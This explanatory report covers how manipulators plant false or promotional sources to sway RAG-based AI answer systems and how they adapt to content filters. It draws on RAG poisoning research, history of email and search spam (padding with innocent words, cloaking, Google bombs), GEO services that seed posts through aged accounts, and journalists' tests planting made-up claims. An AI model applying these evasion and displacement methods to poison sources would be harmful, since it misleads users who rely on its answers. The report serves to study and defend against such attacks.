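# How manipulators adapt to content filters in AI answer systems

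## What are poisoned sources, content filters and adaptive attackers?

An AI answer system is a chatbot, search summary or research agent, such as Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, that looks up sources and writes an answer from them. Since the answer depends on those sources, anyone who can publish or edit text that the system finds may be able to influence the answer. A poisoned source is a page or passage that someone has planted or altered to do this, such as a fake review site or a forum comment praising a product that does not exist. The companies that run answer systems respond with content filters, which are rules or models that keep out suspect sources, passages or answers. An adaptive attacker is a manipulator who knows or learns about a filter and changes what they write or where they put it to get past the filter.

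### One question, from search to answer

In a guide to AI search for website owners, announced in May, Google (2026) describes what happens when someone asks it how to fix a lawn full of weeds. A language model first writes several related searches, such as one for the best herbicides and one for removing weeds without chemicals. Google's ordinary ranking systems run these searches against its index, the stored record of pages that its crawlers have collected. A page can appear in the AI answer only if it is in the index and can appear in normal results with a snippet. The system then looks for specific information in the pages it has found and writes an answer with links.

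Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, because the language model answers using passages retrieved for the question as well as what it learned in training. Many companies run the same design on their own document stores, where the steps are easier to see. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes them in order. Software cuts each document into chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each question gets a vector too, and the retriever picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to it. A reranker, usually a slower and more careful model, re-scores these chunks and keeps the best k, often five or ten. The system puts those passages into a prompt with the question, and the language model writes the answer.

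Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, put this compactly. Let D be the document collection, q the question and P the standing instructions in the prompt. The retriever returns R(q, D), the k documents most similar to q, and the model F produces the answer:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

A manipulator who cannot touch F, R or P can still change y by adding a document to D.

The scores in this basic chain measure whether a passage is on topic, and nothing in the chain tests whether it is true. A passage written for one particular question is about as on topic as a passage can be. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) studied language models that forecast events from news articles. In its experiments, the retriever returned planted articles for 84% of the question–article pairs. A language model that then rated articles for relevance gave the planted ones 5.8 on average and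 the genuine ones 3.4. A version of the forecaster with a stricter relevance cutoff made better forecasts on clean news, but planted articles flipped slightly more of its forecasts (77% against 74%) because the cutoff removed genuine articles faster than planted ones. Web search engines also use quality and spam systems, so these figures describe a simpler pipeline than Google's.

### Retrieval times persuasion

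A poisoned source works only if the retriever picks it and the model then answers differently because of it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which presented the first attack of this kind on RAG, calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two can conflict, because a text identical to the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer for the model to repeat.

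The chance of success is then a product. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, write it as

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

where E is the event that the search returns the altered page to the system, and M the event that the finished report mentions the manipulator's product.

In the lawn example, with invented numbers, a seller of a worthless weedkiller plants a page that the search returns for 60% of the people who ask about weedy lawns. When the model has that page in its prompt, it recommends the product 40% of the time, so the attack succeeds in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of answers. A filter that blocks the page five times out of six lowers the retrieval factor to 0.1 and overall success to 4%. If a warning in the prompt about unfamiliar brands halves the persuasion factor, the warning alone lowers success to 12%. Together they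 lower it to 2%, assuming that the pages that get through the filter are no more persuasive than the rest, which favors the defender. If a million people ask about their lawns, 2% is still 20,000 recommendations.

Different design choices affect the two factors. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured them separately across 432 configurations, covering every combination of their datasets, retrievers, retrieval depths, chunk settings, databases and answering models. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the probability that a poisoned one was among them by about 9 percentage points. A retriever that follows links between related documents lowered it by 17 points compared with keyword matching. Once a poisoned passage was in the prompt, the answering model and the mix of clean and poisoned databases strongly affected whether the attack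 succeeded. The planted passages repeated the wording of the question, which suits keyword matching, so the other retrievers' advantage may be smaller against passages worded differently.

### Where a filter can sit

The earliest place to filter is the index, or the list of sites that the system will accept. A source-level filter admits or rejects whole sites or kinds of site. Google blocks spam at this stage. It tells site owners that planting inauthentic mentions around the web helps less than they might think, because its AI features depend on the same ranking and spam systems as ordinary search, but it gives no figures. Source-level filters use a site's reputation as a proxy for the honesty of its text. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a manipulator who posts on someone else's respected site benefits from that site's reputation. This is easiest on sites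 such as Reddit, Wikipedia or YouTube, which carry user-generated content (text that members of the public can post or edit).

Evidence suggests that language models can't be relied on to judge sources. *The Corroboration Illusion* includes a test in which the same planted articles were attributed to major wire services, obscure domains, or the outlets most common in the collection. The forecast probability moved by about 0.21 under each label, so a rule about sources has to run outside a model like that.

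A passage-level filter evaluates each passage using only that passage's text. One common signal is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Garbled strings have higher perplexity than fluent prose. This kind of filter takes little compute because it can run just once, when a document enters the store. But it can miss false claims that are well written, because a fluent sentence recommending a weedkiller reads the same whether or not the product works.

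Set-level filters run after retrieval and judge the retrieved passages together. Some look for a passage whose removal would change the answer. Others treat a claim as suspect if only one passage supports it. Either method can catch signs of manipulation that aren't visible in any single passage, but both depend on the quality of the other passages.

The last place to check is the finished answer. A program can check, for example, that each cited page supports the sentence it is attached to. But a poisoned page does support its false sentence, so the citation passes, as *Security of Deep Research Agents* notes. Another method is to compare answers from several models. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a system that checks documents when they enter the store and again at retrieval, then has models from three vendors vote on the answer. The three models had all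 read the same poisoned passages, and their agreement reached 0.96 in conditions where the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time.

Tran and colleagues also count traceback among the defences. After a bad answer is discovered, an investigator works out which documents caused it. This is too late to help the person who got the answer, but it can help get the source removed.

### Planted claims, hidden instructions and training data

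Manipulation here means planting false or promotional content. *RAGuard* (2026) calls the false kind "factual poisoning". It assumes an attacker who can write to the document collection, for instance through wiki edits or pages that a crawler will pick up, but who has no access to the model, the question or the prompt. The formal definition in *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) also limits the attack to adding documents.

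Hidden instructions, usually called indirect prompt injection, are a different problem from planted claims. They tell the model to do something, whereas a planted claim gives it supposed evidence. A filter can search for hidden instructions because a page about lawn care, for example, has no reason to contain commands to a language model. A false claim about a weedkiller is harder to filter because it looks like any other claim about a weedkiller. Poisoned training data is also different because it changes what the model has learned, and deleting the page afterwards does not reverse that change.

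Not everyone classifies these attacks this way. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates control over training data from control over resources that a model takes in at run time. But it classifies the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, since both depend on controlling such a resource. A figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include planted claims, and one page can contain both planted claims and injected instructions.

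The line between manipulation and ordinary marketing is also blurred. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or placing content so that AI answer systems cite or recommend it, and much of it is no worse than a well-organised product page. Google bases the distinction on purpose. Its spam policy prohibits making separate pages for every variation of a search primarily to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

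### What the measures count

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the manipulator's answer. This rate depends on what counts as giving the answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested 100 questions from HotpotQA, a standard set that requires combining facts from several documents, with one poisoned passage per question. They scored the same answers in two ways. The false target text appeared in 60 answers without a filter and 60 with a filter called TrustRAG, so the filter seemed to have no effect. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the target, the counts were 35 without the filter and 11 with it.

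Part of the gap comes from answers that mention the false claim in order to question it. Dahal and Xiong checked by hand the 20 cases in which the filter seemed to have introduced the false answer. In 14 of them, the answer cast doubt on the poisoned evidence or rejected it. In the other six, the filter had in fact introduced the false answer. A success rate can also include errors that the model would have made anyway, so Dahal and Xiong compare each poisoned run with a clean one. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes answers that cite a suspect source without reservation from answers that attach a caveat to it.

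A filter's false positive rate is the share of honest material that it wrongly removes. Because poisoned passages are rare in most collections, even a filter with a low rate can remove more honest passages than poisoned ones. If 10 passages in 10,000 are poisoned, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% removes about 100 honest passages to catch at most 10 poisoned ones. Some filters do far worse than 1%. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested two filters on product recommendations. The first kept a brand only if the model could have named it without reading anything, and the second only if the brand appeared in at least four of the ten retrieved pages. The first removed an invented brand in 95% of cases and the second in 90%, but they also removed, on average, 68% and 63% of the legitimate recommendations.

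The corruption share is the fraction of retrieved passages that are poisoned, so one in five is 20%. Filters that compare passages are sensitive to it. One detector that Dahal and Xiong tested, which looks at retrieval scores, intercepted 59 of 60 false answers when one passage was poisoned and none when five were, enough to fill the retrieved set. Filters can fail well before most of the passages are poisoned. Mohanty and colleagues found that their retrieval and answer checks held only up to a share of about 21% on Natural Questions, a large set of questions with Wikipedia passages, though they had expected them to hold up to half. The attack succeeded on 13% of questions with one poisoned passage in five and on 42% with two. The limit ranged from 21% to 56% depending on the collection.

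The share is likely to be highest where honest pages are scarce. A data void is a question on which few reliable pages exist, so a planted page has little competition. The term comes from *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), which discusses search engines. One of its examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people about which the web holds little besides automatically generated weather and property pages. A new page with a little optimisation could reach the first page of results. Other voids open suddenly. After a church shooting in Sutherland Springs in November 2017, people searched for a town that almost nobody had looked up before, and within hours manipulators on Twitter and Reddit had tied its name to "Antifa" in the search results.

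A data void raises both the chance that a planted page is retrieved and the chance that the model relies on it, because there are few other pages to retrieve or compare it with. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad content cannot close a void, because new bad content will surface until somebody writes something better. Even a perfect filter may therefore leave an AI answer system with nothing to answer from, and the system's best response is then to tell the user so.

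### Changing the text or changing the channel

Most published results for filters come from static tests, which use attacks designed without that filter in mind. In a static test by Mohanty and colleagues, their three-layer system cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. They then acted as an adaptive attacker, changing the formatting of the planted documents but not the false claims. All 500 documents passed the entry check, and the attack succeeded on 62% of questions, compared with 56% when there was no defence.

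The reformatted documents fooled the undefended system less often than the originals had (56% against 79%), so a filter that fails to stop an attack may still weaken it by forcing the manipulator to use less effective text. But that benefit is much smaller than the static test suggested, and results like this are why NIST wants researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

Manipulators can adapt to a filter by rewriting a text so that it passes, or by displacement, which means moving to another channel, site or format after a filter closes the first one. A manipulator whose forum posts no longer reach the answer system can put the same sentence on a website, where a filter against user-generated content won't apply to it. Golebiewski and boyd describe a similar, earlier case in ordinary search, though no filter caused it. White supremacist sites had dominated the results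 for one phrase about race and crime. After news coverage filled those results with other material, white nationalists began to promote a slightly different phrase that had no such coverage.

Laboratory tests are much better at measuring rewriting than displacement. The typical experiment fixes the document collection and the route by which poisoned text enters it, so the simulated attacker can't switch to another route. On the live web, a filter can catch all the poisoned text in the channel it covers while the same claims arrive through another. Switching channels usually puts the attacker at a disadvantage, however. A new website usually starts without the search ranking of an established forum, so search will return it to fewer people until it gains one.

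## How did spammers respond to earlier email and search filters?

Spammers used both rewriting and displacement before AI answer systems existed. Email spammers rewrote their messages to get past filters that counted words. Search spammers rewrote their pages, but they also replaced blocked sites with new ones and changed what they sold. Researchers followed some search spam campaigns for months and estimated their sales, which provides evidence on displacement that laboratory tests of AI answer systems mostly don't provide.

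### Innocent words in spam email

A word-based statistical filter learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. It estimates how often each word appears in each kind of message, then scores a new message by adding up the evidence from its words. In the most popular version in the early 2000s, called naive Bayes, the score is

score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legit)]

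The first term of the score reflects how common spam is overall. Each word in the message then raises the score if it is more common in spam and lowers it if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

Because the filter adds up the scores of the words in a message, a spammer can lower the total by adding innocent words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter blocks anything above 2 and an advertisement for pills scores 5. If each innocent word lowers the score by 0.5, seven of them bring it down to 1.5, and the message gets through with the advertisement unchanged.

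Spammers first tried disguising telltale words, writing "vi@gra" for example, and later began adding innocent ones. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. They trained the filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled and set both to a false positive rate of 10%, part of which reflected users' labelling mistakes.

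Random dictionary words backfired. Spammers had already used so many of them that they made a message look more like spam. Common English words helped, but it took at least 845. Words that were frequent in news articles or online discussions and rare in spam worked much better, and words that the spammer had tested on the filter itself worked best:

| How the spammer chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
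|---|---|---|
| From public text, without testing the filter | 112 | 149 |
| From a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| From more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The maximum entropy filter was better by ordinary standards, missing 31% less spam at the same false positive rate. But it gave some words very large weights, and a spammer who could find those words needed only nine. Someone choosing a filter by a static test would therefore have picked the one that was weaker against a spammer with access to it.

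Lowd and Meek point out that testing a filter costs money, so it makes sense only for a big enough target. A spammer with ten million messages to deliver can afford 100,000 tests, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts. Likewise, the most widely used filters in AI answer systems are the most rewarding to probe. Anyone can ask such a system a question and see whether a planted page affected the answer, but each test takes longer than sending an email because a crawler has to find the page first.

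Lowd and Meek considered several defences but found only frequent retraining effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could evade this by copying ordinary paragraphs that contain the right ones. Padding spam with the best words cut the amount blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on examples of the padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. However, the simulated spammer kept using the old word list and never tested the retrained filters for new words. The result supports retraining only if defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek say they assume and hope is the case.

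Retraining can also hurt honest senders. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an experiment in which training a filter on spam padded with common words made it mark more legitimate messages as spam. The experimenters suggested that filters ignore common words.

None of these studies measured whether padded spam still sold pills. It probably did, since a human reader can skip a block of irrelevant words. But a language model reads the whole passage, so text altered to pass a filter may become less persuasive to the model, as happened with the reformatted documents that Mohanty and colleagues tested.

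### Links as votes, and Google bombs

A search engine that ranks pages by their own words has the same weakness as a spam filter, because the person who wants the high ranking writes the words. Google's original ranking formula, PageRank, used links from other pages as well. In simplified form, the score r of a page p is

r(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ r(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is a constant, usually about 0.85. Each page divides most of its score among the pages it links to, so a link from a high-scoring page with few other links raises p's score the most. Google also treated the clickable words of a link as evidence of what the linked page was about, so a page could rank for a phrase that appeared nowhere on it.

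Pranksters used this to make Google bombs, publishing many links with the same wording that all pointed to somebody else's page. In the most famous case, a search for "miserable failure" brought up the official biography of George W. Bush. Search Engine Watch's *Googlebombing Now A "Prank" And Not Web's Opinion, Says Google* dates this case to December 2003.

When Google announced a fix, it explained that the bombs rarely worked on common searches (Google, 2007). They needed an obscure phrase with no relevant results of its own, which Golebiewski and boyd later called a data void. Google knew of fewer than a hundred well-known bombs and had not treated them as a priority. It acted because more and more people assumed that the results were Google's opinion, or that its staff had put them there by hand. Google changed its automatic analysis of links, and most of the affected searches then returned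 articles about the prank instead of its target.

Two years later, a search for "failure" again led to the White House website, by then Barack Obama's, because the old links still pointed there. In the blog post *Detecting Googlebombs*, Google engineer Matt Cutts wrote that one program suppressed known bombs all the time, but the program that found them had to process Google's whole index and had run only five or six times in 2008. When Google ran the detection program again, it caught both the "failure" bomb and a new one for "cheerful achievement". With runs about two months apart, a new bomb could last for weeks before the next run. The program could also miss bombs, and Cutts wrote that an earlier run had not flagged "failure".

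### One page for the crawler, another for the visitor

Unlike Google bombers, sellers of fake drugs had to hide what they were doing, because a search engine would remove any shop it detected. Many used cloaking, which means showing one page to the search engine's crawler and another to visitors. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces the term to at least 1999. The text that ranked best often looked nothing like the page a seller wanted customers to see, and cloaking let the seller use both. The web server could recognize a crawler by, for example, its declared name or network address. Cloakers often used hacked sites with good reputations, whose owners would see the normal page when they visited directly.

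Wang and colleagues measured cloaking with a program that fetched search results as a visitor and again as a crawler, then compared the versions. It covered more than 47 million results from Google, Yahoo and Bing over five months in 2011. On average, 9.4% of Google's top 100 results for drug searches were cloaked, compared with about 1% for trending topics. The median drug search had 7% of its results cloaked, but "viagra 50mg canada" had 61%. Longer searches suggested by Google's autocomplete returned 3.5 times as many cloaked results as the trending searches they were based on. The researchers attribute this to weaker competition for the longer phrases.

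The search engines did respond, and about 40% of cloaked results for trending topics disappeared from Google's top 100 within a day, twice the rate for results in general. But more than 80% of the pages were still cloaking a week later and could still appear in other searches. Wang and colleagues estimated that most cloaked results kept their rankings for at least 12 hours. They concluded that cloaking would remain worthwhile as long as the revenue from 12 hours of visitors exceeded the cost of promoting the page.

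Spammers then found a form of cloaking that this kind of comparison could miss. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) found that sellers of counterfeit luxury goods often sent crawlers and visitors the same page, but with code that made a visitor's browser display a shop on top of it. To detect this, a search engine has to run every page in a full browser, which takes far more computing power than reading its text. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), written mostly by Google researchers, reported that cloaking still hindered security crawlers.

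### Inside one search spam network

Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013), in *Juice*, studied a spammer who controlled a botnet, in this case a network of hacked websites that linked to each other to raise their search rankings. After about 40 attempts, the researchers persuaded the owner of one hacked site to send them the spammer's code. They used it to join the network and monitor it for nine months from October 2011, and combined the results with search data they had collected earlier that year.

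They also recovered nearly every major version of the code since August 2010, which shows how the operator changed it. The first version recognised crawlers by the name they sent. Less than two months later, part of the network was checking crawlers' IP addresses instead, which are harder to fake. In the summer of 2011, the operator began altering copied images so Google would not recognise them as duplicates. That autumn, the operator switched from trending topics to searches for cheap software, and then to less common searches for Mac software.

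The network was small, with 695 active sites on average, but at its peak, between 18 and 28 April 2011, it supplied 58% of the cloaked results that the researchers found on Google. It could fill the results for a new search within 24 hours, while Google took more than 48 hours to start counteracting it. The operator achieved this without being especially careful. After one update, a third of the sites were still running old code, and the network went on linking to sites that had already been cleaned. Wang and colleagues take the low turnover of sites as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on the operator.

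Cleaning up the hacked sites did little. The researchers wrote to nearly 70 owners, but only seven removed the code. Faster cleaning might not have been enough either. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin found in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011) that about a third of the results for 218 drug searches were hacked sites. They then tracked such searches for four years. The median time to clean a hacked site eventually fell to around 15 days, eWeek reported, but the attackers compensated by hacking more sites. In late 2012, the attackers' links made up nearly 60% of results for drugs and other fraud-prone subjects.

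The botnet in *Juice* declined when its main source of income disappeared. It had sent most of its visitors to fake antivirus programs, which frighten people into paying to remove viruses they do not have. In the summer of 2011, the FBI and others acted against that industry. The operator tried pirated software, malicious downloads and paid clicks, but the botnet never regained its earlier level of activity. By December it had stopped redirecting visitors.

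The takedown does not explain the whole decline. The number of working spam results had been falling since late April, as Google put warnings on more of them and site owners cleaned up their sites. But the operator had recovered from earlier warnings by promoting a new set of sites, and did not recover this way after the takedown. This suggests that cutting off payment works better than removing pages, but the evidence is limited to one botnet and one takedown, and the researchers counted spam results rather than income.

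### Demotion, warning labels and seized domains

*Search + Seizure* came closer to measuring income. Every day from November 2013 to July 2014, the researchers collected Google's top 100 results for 1,600 searches for luxury goods. They found 2.7 million spam results leading to more than 7,400 counterfeit shops, and used a classifier to attribute 58% of those results to 52 campaigns.

They estimated sales by placing test orders and stopping before payment. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the numbers on two test orders showed how many orders customers had started in between. If a test order on Monday is number 1,000 and one the next Monday is number 1,071, customers started 70 orders that week. This overstates sales, because some customers also stop before paying, but it shows when sales rise or fall.

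In the four campaigns that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, orders tended to rise and fall with the number of spam results. One campaign, called KEY, lost most of its results in mid-December 2013. Its orders slowed soon afterwards, and its shops later stopped processing purchases. Demotion by Google is a likely cause, but the researchers could not rule out that the operator had stopped promoting the sites. Another campaign almost vanished from the top 10 in March 2014 but kept hundreds of results elsewhere in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. Partial demotion may therefore leave a spammer's business intact.

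Warning labels had much less effect, mainly because few results carried them. Google put "This site may be hacked" under only 2.5% of the spam results. It usually labelled a site's home page and not the inner pages that spammers were using. Labelling every spam result from the same sites would have raised the share by about half, to under 4%. Google also took between 13 and 32 days, on average, to label a site, and people could still click through to labelled sites.

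Luxury brands instead went to court, and two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 web addresses in about two years. The researchers saw only 290 shops seized during the study, or 3.9% of the total, and those shops had typically been open for about two months. The campaigns sent visitors from 187 of the 290 to replacement shops, on average within one or two weeks. When a brand seized the address of a fake Abercrombie shop in the UK, orders there fell immediately, but the campaign had a new address working within 24 hours, and orders at three of its other shops held steady. A campaign selling fake Chanel bags had already moved to a second address when the brand seized the first.

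Spammers also had a cost advantage, since a new address cost a few dollars and seizing one through the courts cost 50 to 100 times as much. Wang and colleagues recommend acting against a whole campaign at once, because a campaign can easily replace a single shop. Their own purchases from these shops all went through only three banks. The banks may therefore be another place to intervene, which fits what happened to the fake antivirus business, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

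### From ten links to one answer

A counterfeit shop earned nothing until somebody clicked on a link. Wang and colleagues estimated that the fake Chanel shop, whose visitor statistics were publicly accessible, made about one sale for every 151 visits. Visitors who didn't buy could go back to the results page and try another link.

An AI answer system does much of this comparing for the user, so a false claim can influence someone who never visits its source and may see no competing page. A warning label beside a link would not reach that person, and seizing the site would not change an answer they had already read. In 2007, Google worried that people were mistaking search results for its own opinion. That mistake is easier to make when the system states the claim in its own words.

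Demotion could work better in AI answer systems than it did against counterfeit shops. A shop's page in 40th place could still attract shoppers, but it has no influence on an answer written from the top ten passages. However, a page that ranks badly for the original question may rank well for one of the narrower searches the system derives from that question, and Wang and colleagues found cloaking to be most common in narrow searches.

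Spammers used cloaking to show the crawler harmless text and visitors the scam. To influence an AI answer, a manipulator has to show the crawler the false claim, and can show human visitors a harmless page. The manipulation is then harder to notice for a person who checks the link, but the platform's filter has access to the same text that misleads the model, whereas the filters of 2011 often had no access to the scam text.

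When readers don't click through from an AI answer, researchers also have fewer visits and orders to count, so it is harder to measure how a filter affects a manipulator's income. Cutting off payments could still hurt manipulators who sell something, because they need customers to pay them. It wouldn't affect those who only want readers to believe a claim, since they don't need a shop or a bank.

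## Where do commercial manipulators go when platforms tighten their rules?

A company that wants AI answer systems to recommend it can start by publishing an article on its own website that ranks, for example, the best accounting software and puts its own product first. A person who opens the page can see that the company wrote it, but someone who gets the ranking in an AI answer may not.

### The hot-dog test

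Early in 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tried this with a false claim about himself. He posted an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that had never taken place. Some of the other journalists were real and had agreed to appear, and he made up the rest. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write, and Anthropic's Claude was the only leading chatbot that did not repeat the ranking as fact.

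This was an easy case because, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out, Google's data showed almost no searches for the subject, which made it a data void that one page could fill. Germain also published a list of fictional traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, and Google's AI Overview described two of the officers as real.

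Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published an article claiming that she was the hot-dog champion, but the answer she got still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a planted claim can strengthen it, and whoever fills a data void first has an advantage over later manipulators.

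Germain also found serious cases, such as answers about a medical product that relied on a company's fake study. These cases don't show how common the tactic is. He mentioned a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best of something, cited a company's ranking of itself about 44% of the time, but that figure is second-hand and doesn't separate misleading lists from fair ones. The strongest warnings come from consultants. Lily Ray, who gave Germain the original tip, told the BBC that users should assume they are being manipulated until better systems exist. This is the opinion of an expert whose search consultancy advises companies on AI search.

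### What Google changed in May and June

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam in its search policy, alongside attempts to manipulate rankings. Google uses automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers to find violations, and it may demote an offending site or remove it from the results.

Google's *Latest documentation updates* lists this change as a clarification that the policies apply to all of Google Search. Ticong (2026) reported in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google said it had already been enforcing these rules. If so, the change was a warning to site owners and gave Google no new powers.

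A rule based on purpose is hard to apply to a single page. A company that ranks its own software first may be trying to manipulate AI answers, or it may think its software is the best. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that in the spring Google also warned against self-serving lists.

Six weeks later, Google released a spam update, which improves the automated systems that detect spam. Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026) reported that it ran worldwide from 24 to 26 June and came with no new policies or named targets. Google called it a normal update. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) reported that it did not target link spam or the abuse of other sites' reputations. The update therefore enforced some of Google's existing rules, but Google hasn't disclosed whether the update removed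 any pages that manipulated AI answers. Another spam update ran from 18 to 21 August, according to Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026).

Exceptions to some of Google's rules could also affect where manipulators go. Its site reputation policy prohibits publishing material on someone else's established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. But Google lists forums, comment sections and press release services as examples that do not break this policy. Other rules still apply there, such as the ban on optimised links in forum comments.

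The site reputation policy also works differently in the European Economic Area, where Google changed its enforcement in August. Google may now rank offending pages there separately from the rest of the site, so they lose the site's reputation but aren't penalised, whereas elsewhere a reviewer can penalise them.

Google's policy covers only its own search results. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cite mostly from the top of their own rankings, which almost never include the pages that Google or Bing return. A page that Google demotes may therefore still appear in another company's answers. The study did not follow demoted pages, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

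### What GEO companies sell

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is now a trade. GEO companies most often tell publishers to add question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes, author details and data labels that software can read. It is unclear whether this works. Google disputes some common GEO advice in its guide for site owners. The research survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) concluded that general rules transfer poorly from one setting to another. It also found that competition can erode the gains, and that changes meant to influence the model can make a page harder to retrieve.

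Some companies post material on other people's sites. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 providers between January 2025 and March 2026, eight serving the Chinese market and five the English one. Most offered to monitor AI answers and write content. At least three, all in the Chinese market, also offered to place posts on several public sites. Entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in the Chinese market, and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English one. The providers claimed between five and 800 clients each, but the researchers did not verify these figures.

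The researchers, who work at Fudan University in China, also tested the service by buying it. They invented a scientific imaging technique, posed as its developers and paid one provider $14. Within 28 minutes, 13 posts about the technique had appeared on five Chinese sites. Within another hour, Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, had cited one of the posts and repeated some of its invented details. This result was measured, but it comes from a single purchase on a subject with no competition.

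The provider posted from accounts with a history of writing about unrelated commercial subjects, which helped it get past restrictions on newcomers. Toutiao, a news platform also owned by ByteDance, requires at least 1,000 followers and a minimum readership before an account can publish articles. The researchers' new accounts could not post there, but the provider placed four posts. A rule against new accounts therefore hinders someone acting alone much more than it hinders a company that can reuse old accounts for many clients.

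The provider also asked which AI answer system to target, which makes sense because each system relies on different sites. When Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to 10 systems, pairs of systems shared an average of only about seven of their 20 most-cited sites. Some systems cited their owner's sites more often than other systems did. Sites owned by ByteDance, Doubao's owner, made up 26% of Doubao's citations, over 13 times their share in the other systems. Closing one site to manipulators may therefore protect one AI answer system but do little for another.

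Clients may find it hard to tell whether a provider's work has any effect. ConsumerAffairs (2026) described an experiment by Fractl, a marketing agency, in which roughly half of the brands that AI models recommended changed when someone repeated the question. A provider can wait for a favourable answer and show it to the client, even if the answer would have appeared without the provider's help. In the same experiment, AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, which is the highest rate rather than the average. Fractl has a commercial interest in the subject.

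### Which invented topics reached AI answers

Liu and colleagues also ran larger tests with their own posts. For each of the 10 systems, they chose the most-cited site where they could publish, which gave them nine different sites in total. In April 2026 they posted an article about each of three topics on every site. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, the topics were an invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a fictional keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained distinctive details, such as made-up numbers, so the researchers could recognise its influence in an answer. They then asked every system five questions about each topic every day for a week.

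| Topic | Systems that cited an article (of 10) | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 63% | 32% |
| Future of junior programmers | 3 | 19% | 4% |
| Fictional keyboard | 3 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages cover only the systems that cited an article on that topic, from the day they first did so. Across all systems, topics and days, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

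ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search all cited the invented concept within a week. None of them cited the keyboard, and only Perplexity cited an article about programmers. Existing discussion of programmers' jobs probably crowded out the planted articles on that topic, but this can't explain the keyboard result, because the keyboard was also invented. The keyboard questions were about choosing and buying a product, so searches may have returned many pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues could not isolate the cause because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

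The researchers tested 10 more invented topics, including products, places, foods and entertainment, with only three posts each. Nine of the 10 reached at least one system, and a typical topic reached about five. Overall, 32% of answers cited a post and 29% repeated a planted detail. But all 10 topics were fictional and harmless, so the result is weak evidence of whether a seller could break into a market full of real brands.

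An answer can cite an article without being influenced by it. After Perplexity first found the concept articles, it cited them in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail. The articles therefore succeeded at retrieval but showed no sign of persuasion, the other factor in a poisoning attack.

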